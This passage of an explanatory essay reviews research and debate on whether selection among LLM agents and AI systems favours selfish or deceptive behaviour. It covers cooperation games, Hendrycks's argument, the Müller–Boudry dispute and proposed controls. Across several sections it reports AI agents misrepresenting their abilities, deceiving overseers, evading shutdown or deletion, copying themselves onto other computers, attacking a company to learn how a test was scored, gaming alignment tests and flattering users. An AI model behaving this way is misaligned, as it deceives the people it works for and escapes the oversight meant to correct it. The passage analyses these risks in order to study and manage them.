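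When the population consisted of a single table of six, selection favoured Qwen, which contributed the least relative to its tablemates. At a 90 per cent risk of catastrophe, groups met the target in 47 per cent of games when selection determined how often each model was present, compared with 76 per cent when each model was equally likely to be present.

A model that causes its own group to fail can still spread. If one Qwen agent gives 18 units and five Gemini agents give 20 each, the pool reaches 118 and misses the target. With a 90 per cent risk of losing what they kept, the Qwen agent can expect to end up with 2.2 of its remaining 22 units, and each Gemini agent with 2 of its remaining 20. On average, the Qwen agent loses almost everything but still finishes ahead of every agent it competes with. Contributors to the shared pot lose for the same reason when the four players are the whole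 population.

The Qwen agent would do far worse than agents in other groups where six Gemini agents met the target exactly and kept 20 units each. In Huynh and colleagues' calculations, Gemini replaced Qwen as the favoured model once the population had seven or eight members, at both moderate and high risk. Qwen was still favoured at a 10 per cent risk, where nobody should contribute. Players who gave nothing could expect to keep 36 units, while those in a group of typical Qwen agents could expect only about 20.

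A larger population helped the contributors here, whereas larger groups hurt them in Willis and colleagues' simulations. Both results match the shared-pot game, in which contributors do better against free-riders when the population is larger and worse when the groups are larger, although the games in the two studies are more complicated. Designers who want agents to cooperate should therefore worry less about the total number of agents than about how many share each resource and whose earnings the agents compare.

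The 76 per cent for random choice also makes that option look better than it is, because it includes Grok. Grok's groups always met the target and so avoided catastrophe, but they wasted most of what they were trying to protect. They gave so much that, across all levels of risk, each player could expect to keep only about 5 of its 40 units.

The outcome also depends on which models compete. When Huynh and colleagues strengthened selection or enlarged the population further, the winners stayed the same, but they sometimes changed when the researchers weakened selection or removed one of the models. The calculations are therefore more useful for explaining how competition within a group can reward a small contributor than for predicting which model would win elsewhere.

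### Selecting groups of agents

Population size affects group selection only indirectly, by changing whom agents compete with. Luis Celiktemel and colleagues compared selection on individuals with selection on groups in *Group Selection Promotes Prosocial Prompts in Populations of LLM Agents* (2026). According to Huynh and colleagues, selection on individuals produced prompts that led agents to defect, while group selection preserved prosocial prompts, which led agents to favour others' interests as well as their own.

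The experiments with beetles and hens would lead one to expect this result. But group selection happens in a simulation because somebody wrote a rule for it, just as it happened in Muir's hens because he decided to breed from whole cages. The result supports group selection as a way to breed cooperative prompts, though it does not show that competition between users or firms would select among groups in the same way.

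Selecting whole groups also leaves the problem of correlated traits, because it favours agents that improve whatever the operator measures about the group. Suppose an operator copies the prompts of whichever team of agents finishes the most tasks at the lowest cost. Competition within the team no longer matters, but if careful checking uses extra tokens and nobody tests the finished work, selection will favour teams that check less.

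### Agents that change without being copied

Populations of agents can also change because individual agents change. Batu El and James Zou studied competition for an audience in *Moloch's Bargain* (2025). Pilgrim and colleagues report that agents trained to win approval in this competition also behaved more harmfully, so rewarding one trait changed another, as it did with the arithmetic agents. Training adjusts the model itself, so an undesirable trait can develop without any agent going bankrupt or being copied.

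Pilgrim and colleagues also describe an experiment by Zonghao Ying and others (2026) in which agents bid for contracts and rewrote their own instructions after reflecting on the results. The agents began to misrepresent their abilities and won more contracts by doing so. Unlike the arithmetic agents, they could see which behavior won contracts, so they were acting strategically as well as adapting.

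High individual scores do not always come at the group's expense. In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Johnson (2026) had seven agents built on small, older language models repeatedly decide whether to use a shared resource. The agents adjusted their behaviour and, in one version, formed factions. When the resource could serve only one agent at a time, the system with factions was overloaded in 91.5 per cent of rounds, while agents that followed their model's forecasts won 84.2 per cent of the time.

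Johnson compares this to the rule of the strong in *Lord of the Flies*. But agents in this game win an overloaded round by staying away from the resource, which is mostly how the winners succeeded. The experiment shows that some agents can prosper while the system fails, but not that their success caused the failure.

Agents can also set rules that keep a group from ruining itself. Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, designed a simulation based partly on Ostrom's work. Agents harvest a shared, renewable resource and can give up some of their earnings to punish one another. After each round they propose rules in ordinary language and vote for one. Nobody tells them how their choices affect their earnings, so they must learn this from their own and others' results. Gupta and colleagues measure success by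 how long the group lasts before the resource collapses or an agent starves, and by how close the harvest comes to the largest sustainable one.

Gupta and colleagues first tested the design with ten simple programmed agents that copied the harvesting habits and norms of higher earners. Cooperation faded after the researchers disabled punishment in round 15. Language-model agents instead read about other agents' actions and results and then decided what to do. The researchers report that punishment and social learning could produce cooperation in several models, though the models differed in how well they sustained it.

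Like the villagers of Törbel, the language-model agents could discuss a rule before adopting it. When agents can reason about a shared resource, vote and punish, their cooperation may come from foresight, selection or both. Pilgrim and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by hiding the payment rule from their agents, but this also prevented the agents from forming the kind of institution that might have helped.

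### What the experimenters decided

In all of these experiments, the researchers set the conditions for selection by deciding which agents could leave copies, how accurately to copy them and how strongly payoffs affected the outcome. Pilgrim and colleagues adjusted the rewording instruction, population size and number of rounds after a pilot. Willis and colleagues assumed that users learn one another's payoffs, have no brand loyalty and can switch models at no cost. They present their results as a guide to risks and differences between models, not as forecasts.

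*When groups attract* (2026) asked six families of language models whether they would prefer a rule for imitation based on the success of individuals, of groups, or of both. The models tended to favour the rule that used both. They were also more likely to contribute to a public good when a prompt gave them a group-oriented identity than when it gave them an individual one. These were choices in a hypothetical situation, and a company can copy its most profitable prompts regardless of which rule the models prefer.

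The games are also much simpler than most work that people give to agents. In Willis and colleagues' games, players could only cooperate or defect, and they could not communicate or identify one another, so they could not develop reputations. The studies cover few models, often small ones that are cheap to run in large numbers, and the same model can behave differently with a different prompt.

Huynh and colleagues replaced the moral language in their instructions with neutral wording and told each agent that "the only thing that matters to you is your own final cash payoff". At a 10 per cent risk, GPT-5.6 Luna's average contribution fell from about 20 units to 7.7, while Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite still gave about 20. They calculated selection only under the original instructions, so the new ones might have produced a different winner.

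## Whether natural selection will shape AI systems in use

In the laboratory, researchers decide which agents to copy, but in ordinary use many companies and individuals make these decisions separately and for different reasons. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argued that these decisions may amount to natural selection and favour AI systems that act against human interests.

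### Hendrycks's argument

Hendrycks argues that the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish if two premises hold. The first is that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development, because competition pushes companies and armies to adopt whatever works best and drop precautions that slow them down. The second is that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour. Some developers may build unselfish systems, but Hendrycks expects selfish ones to outcompete them.

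He supports the first premise by going through Lewontin's three conditions. AI systems will vary because people want them for different jobs and give them different goals. New systems will resemble old ones because developers modify existing models or reuse their designs and training data. And some systems will spread more than others because they are useful or merely seem useful.

To support the second premise, Hendrycks imagines that most companies tell their agents not to break the law, while a less scrupulous company tells its agents not to get caught. That company's agents have more options, so they tend to do better, and rivals copy them. Agents that deceive their overseers or make themselves hard to switch off also last longer. New versions might appear within minutes, so millions of generations could pass in a human lifetime.

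Hendrycks calls an AI system selfish if its behaviour spreads its own information at others' expense, regardless of intent. He adds that a system that takes over someone's job is often selfish in this sense. This broad definition makes the second premise easier to accept but the conclusion less alarming. A dishwasher that puts kitchen staff out of work might count as selfish, but nobody expects it to seize power. Hendrycks needs to show that deceiving people or evading control, in particular, leads to more copies of a system. In his example, breaking the law is profitable only if the company usually escapes punishment or the fines are smaller than the profits.

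In Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023), an economist complained that Hendrycks offered verbal arguments where evolutionary biologists would have built a model.

### Who copies AI systems today

Lewontin's conditions already hold for AI systems, at least loosely, but different people do the selecting at different stages:

| Who selects | What they copy or change | Typical criteria |
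|---|---|---|
| Developers | Models, training data and methods | Test scores, cost, sales, safety |
| Companies that use AI | Prompts, agent designs, choice of model | Cost and quality of the work |
| Individual users | Settings, choice of model | Whether they like the answers |
| People who download open models | Modified and merged models | Whatever they want |

Developers can shut down every copy of a model that runs only on computers they control, but they cannot recall an open model, because anyone can download its files, change them and share the result.

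The strength of inheritance also varies. A company that copies a successful prompt keeps nearly all of its instructions. But if the company switches to another developer's model, the same prompt may produce quite different behaviour and lose some of what made it successful.

A developer can also look ahead, unlike a bear chasing deer. A developer who finds in testing that a new model lies can retrain it before anyone uses it. The first premise is therefore true in the weak sense that selection takes place. Hendrycks expects selection to outweigh deliberate design, but that is much less certain.

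### Breeders and ecosystems

In *Evolvable AI*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in April 2026, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry make the more cautious claim that evolvable AI may soon emerge. They define evolvable AI as systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution.

Selection could act on AI systems in two scenarios. In a breeder scenario, people set the criteria for success and control reproduction. In an ecosystem scenario, selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes. Tierra, a simulation in which small programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time, is an enclosed example of an ecosystem. Nobody wrote the programs to exploit one another, but parasites evolved, followed by programs that exploited the parasites.

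Müller and colleagues worry that people could lose control of the AI systems they breed, even though farmers kept control of cattle. Farmers selected for traits such as milk and fur, which do not help a cow to escape, whereas AI developers select for cognitive ability, which may help a system to deceive its overseers. A system would not have to be more intelligent than its overseers to manipulate them. HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* gives the example of the rabies virus, which manipulates much cleverer animals.

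Evolvable AI could also change faster than organisms, because it could pass on what it had learned and redesign itself without waiting for useful mutations. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* compares this with bacteria that acquire antibiotic resistance by copying genes from unrelated bacteria. A language model might similarly find and add code that helps it replicate.

Attempts to remove such systems could make them harder to remove. Suppose 10,000 agents are copying themselves across the internet, and ten of them can evade a program that deletes 99 per cent of the others. After the program runs once, about 100 ordinary agents and the ten evaders remain, and the evaders' share rises from 0.1 to 9 per cent. If all the survivors then multiply equally and the program runs again, the evaders' share rises to 91 per cent. This happens only if the survivors can reproduce, so Müller and colleagues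 want centralised human control over the reproduction of AI systems. According to the HUN-REN Centre's announcement, this control must be "absolute and complete".

*Robot Evolution* made a similar proposal for evolving robots. A central facility would build every new robot, test it before release and stop production in an emergency. Such control would be harder to enforce for software, which needs only a suitable computer.

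### Domesticated or feral

In *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), Boudry and Friederich had already answered Hendrycks by comparing AI systems with domesticated animals. They accept that AI development meets the minimal definition of natural selection. But, following Godfrey-Smith, they treat evolution as more or less Darwinian, and argue that it is less so the more it is directed by intelligent planners. If people select AI systems for obedience, even intense market competition need not favour selfish ones. They agree that AI could become dangerous if it went feral, that is, reproduced without human control.

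Müller and colleagues say that the AI researchers behind the Darwin Gödel Machine have come close to creating an ecosystem. This program keeps an archive of coding agents, uses a language model to modify one of them, and tests the result on programming tasks. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry replies that people chose those tasks and therefore still decide which agents leave descendants. He also denies that greater ability brings a desire to escape, since chess programs now far surpass grandmasters and are no harder to control. The comparison is weak because a chess program can only choose moves, while an agent that can write code and use other computers has ways to evade control.

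Müller and colleagues also argued that Boudry and Friederich had assumed too much central control. Users and competitors can copy and alter open models, and later users may undo a developer's selection for docility. Boudry responds that many independent farmers and dog owners also produced crops and breeds without central control. Because the owners wanted different things, dogs did not all evolve in one direction. If criminals breed agents for hacking, the harm comes from the criminals' aims, much as tobacco companies made cigarettes more addictive to increase profits.

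The two sides disagree most about deception. Müller and colleagues think language models already show it, while Boudry attributes these cases to imitation. He argues that a model trained on human writing will produce lies when a scenario calls for them, just as it will declare its love in a romance. He adds in *What Does AI Want?* that a moth leaves more offspring if it fools birds, whereas a language model's future copies do not depend on whether it fools anyone.

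This goes too far. If customers keep the model whose answers look best, a model that hides its mistakes may spread faster than one that admits them. It can spread without a wish to survive, as the prompts in the arithmetic market did. Boudry is more convincing when he points out that developers retrain models they catch behaving deceptively, though this selects only against deception that developers can detect.

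Boudry condensed his case into a letter to PNAS, which Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answered in July in *Reply to Boudry*. They argue that developers of complex systems can test only behaviour, not everything that produces it, and so may miss rare disasters. Suppose an agent fails catastrophically once in 10,000 tasks. A test of 1,000 tasks has about a 90 per cent chance of finding no failures, but a million tasks in ordinary use will produce about 100. Boudry replies that dog breeders always judged dogs by appearance and behaviour, without understanding genetics. That is true, but a developer may release a faulty model to millions of people at once, while a breeder's mistake produces one bad litter.

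Müller and colleagues also cite research in which AI systems copied themselves without being told to, or broke into other computers and copied themselves there. They acknowledge that evolution did not produce these abilities but say the abilities could make an ecosystem scenario possible. Because the outcome could be catastrophic, they want regulation before the danger is certain. Boudry warns that excessive precaution also does harm, and cites deaths from air pollution caused by fossil fuels that nuclear power could have replaced.

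Both sides support restrictions on self-replicating agents, and Boudry would ban their release. But he expects feral AI to lead to a long contest between attackers and defenders, as computer viruses have, and notes that parasites rarely exterminate their hosts. This offers limited reassurance, because any parasites that did so would probably have died out too.

### Danger without selfishness

Ramsey and Tao (2026) deny that selfishness is the source of the danger. AI systems can do harm without it. The agents in the arithmetic market, for example, became less accurate because accuracy used tokens, not because they gained by misleading anyone.

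AI systems can also escape human control without generations of selection for escape. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part, apparently mainly to find out how the test was scored.

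*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) agrees with Boudry and Friederich that selection for usefulness gives AI systems no reason to want to dominate people. The paper argues that the danger is sycophancy, the tendency to please users by agreeing with them. It cites cases of psychosis and suicide among people whose chatbots had encouraged their unhealthy thinking. In such cases, the trait that led users to choose a system can also harm them.

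Selection can also favour aligned behaviour, which benefits people. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) provides the kind of formal model that Hendrycks's early critic wanted. In this model, the reproduction of AI systems depends partly on whether humans reciprocate their help. Aligned behaviour can then protect an AI lineage against risks that affect all its members at once.

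A simple calculation shows how such protection works. Suppose self-directed agents quadruple in good years and fall by 90 per cent in bad ones, while aligned agents grow by 10 per cent every year. Over one good year and one bad year, a lineage of only self-directed agents shrinks to 0.4 times its original size, while one of only aligned agents grows to 1.21 times. A lineage that keeps equal numbers of each from year to year grows to 1.53 times, so selection favours the mixture over either type alone. In the model, however, selection favours no alignment at all if AI systems target their aligned behaviour too inaccurately.

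### Evidence that could settle the dispute

To find out whether an ecosystem scenario is developing, researchers could look for its ingredients. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose checking a system for five properties:

- It can copy itself or start new instances without human help.
- Its prompts, memories, tools or code persist in later versions.
- It can produce variants, for example by rewriting its own code.
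- Rewards, sales or success at evading control affect which variants persist.
- It can act on its surroundings through browsers, cloud computers or other tools.

A system with all five could evolve without a breeder. To find out which traits selection favours in it, researchers would need records of which versions descended from which, and Rana and Singh want developers of powerful agents to keep them. Researchers could then use the Price equation to test whether deceptive versions leave more descendants than honest ones. As in the arithmetic experiment, they would have to separate the effect of selection from the changes made when developers or models rewrite a prompt.

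Hendrycks's view would gain support if deceptive versions of AI systems spread despite developers' efforts to remove them. Boudry's would gain support if those versions consistently declined, even in markets where deception brings short-term profits. Copies that kept reproducing after their operators tried to delete them would be evidence of an ecosystem scenario.

Better scores on developers' own safety tests would be weaker evidence. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) gives each belief two values, one for its performance on alignment tests and one for its actual effects. When developers repeatedly select models by their test results, deceptive beliefs can take over the population. Researchers would therefore need tests that developers had not used to decide which models to keep.

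### When every breeder chooses alone

Boudry is probably right that most AI systems today resemble livestock more than wild animals. But his comparison does not show that the results will be good for everyone, because each breeder selects for its own purposes.

Suppose 50 haulage companies of equal size use AI agents to plan their loads. Overloading a lorry saves a company 100 per trip but does 300 of damage to the road. The companies share all repair costs equally through a tax, so a company pays only 6 of the 300 in damage from each of its overloaded trips, and gains 94 whatever the others do. If companies copy the instructions of the most profitable agents, overloading will spread, even if no manager asks for it. Once every lorry is overloaded, each company saves 100 per trip but pays 300 in tax, so it is 200 worse off per trip than if none had overloaded.

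Throughout this process, each company can read, edit or delete its agent's instructions, and no agent has escaped or copied itself. This is still a breeder scenario, in which people control every copy, but nobody is selecting for the welfare of the group. The variety of human preferences, which Boudry finds reassuring, does not help here, because companies that disagree about almost everything else still want lower costs.

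*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), by Lewis Hammond and colleagues, lists selection pressures among seven factors that can make systems of many AI agents dangerous. According to the paper, how developers train agents and how users choose among them can both favour undesirable behaviour. This can happen even when each user's choice is reasonable on its own, as in the case of the haulage companies.

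### Testing, pricing and selecting

Testing one haulage agent on one lorry would show that it saves money, but a researcher would have to simulate many companies that share a road and copy one another's agents to discover the damage. Such tests should vary the number of agents that share a resource, since groups of four and of 64 gave very different results in the laboratory. The winners in those experiments also depended on which models took part and how users copied them, so researchers can use population tests to find ways things can go wrong, but not to prove that a population will be safe.

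Charging for the harm changes which agents succeed. A charge of more than 94 for each overloaded trip would remove the advantage of overloading. If inspectors caught only one overloaded trip in 20, the fine would have to exceed 1,880. Even then, selection might favour agents that hide overloading from inspectors, so the authorities would have to keep checking whether inspections still worked. A charge also works only if someone pays it, and an agent that copied itself onto stolen computers would not.

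Selecting on group results would resemble Muir's choice of whole cages of hens. A road authority could compare regions and require all companies to use the planning rules from the region with the lowest total cost, including repairs. This would work only if regions differed and the authority could impose the rules it chose. If the authority left accidents out of the total, it might select rules that protected the roads by making tired drivers work longer hours.

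Central control of reproduction addresses escaped agents better than any of these measures, but it would not stop the haulage companies from ruining their roads. To prevent that, a controller would also have to consider the combined harm from approved agents. It would then have great power over other people's businesses, and its aims might not match the public's. Rana and Singh propose narrower rules, under which agents could not acquire cloud computers or deploy themselves without supervision. Each variant would carry a signature that its developer could revoke and would have to pass shutdown tests before release.

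### Humans and AI as one individual

More speculatively, selection may act on humans and AI together. Rainey and Hochberg (2025), in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, argue that humans and AI may come to depend on each other so much that they form a single individual, which selection would act on as a whole. This would be a major transition that joins unrelated partners, like the merger of microbes that produced the eukaryotic cell.

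Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, describes how an individual made up of a human and an AI could pass on its traits. Children already inherit their parents' genes. If parents' AI devices also passed their algorithms to the children's devices, combinations of people and algorithms that led to more children would become more common. A cultural practice could ensure that the devices passed from one generation to the next, so they would not need to reproduce biologically.

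Most people now get AI from companies rather than from their parents, and millions of people use the same models. Families therefore differ little in the AI they use, so selection between families has little to act on. Developers also release many new versions within one human generation, so which versions spread depends much more on sales than on how many children users have. An algorithm passed only from parents to children could last only if the families using it had children, but one that strangers can also download could spread even if it harmed the families that used it.

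Even if selection acted on people and their devices together, it would favour the combinations that left the most descendants, whether or not the people in them were happy.
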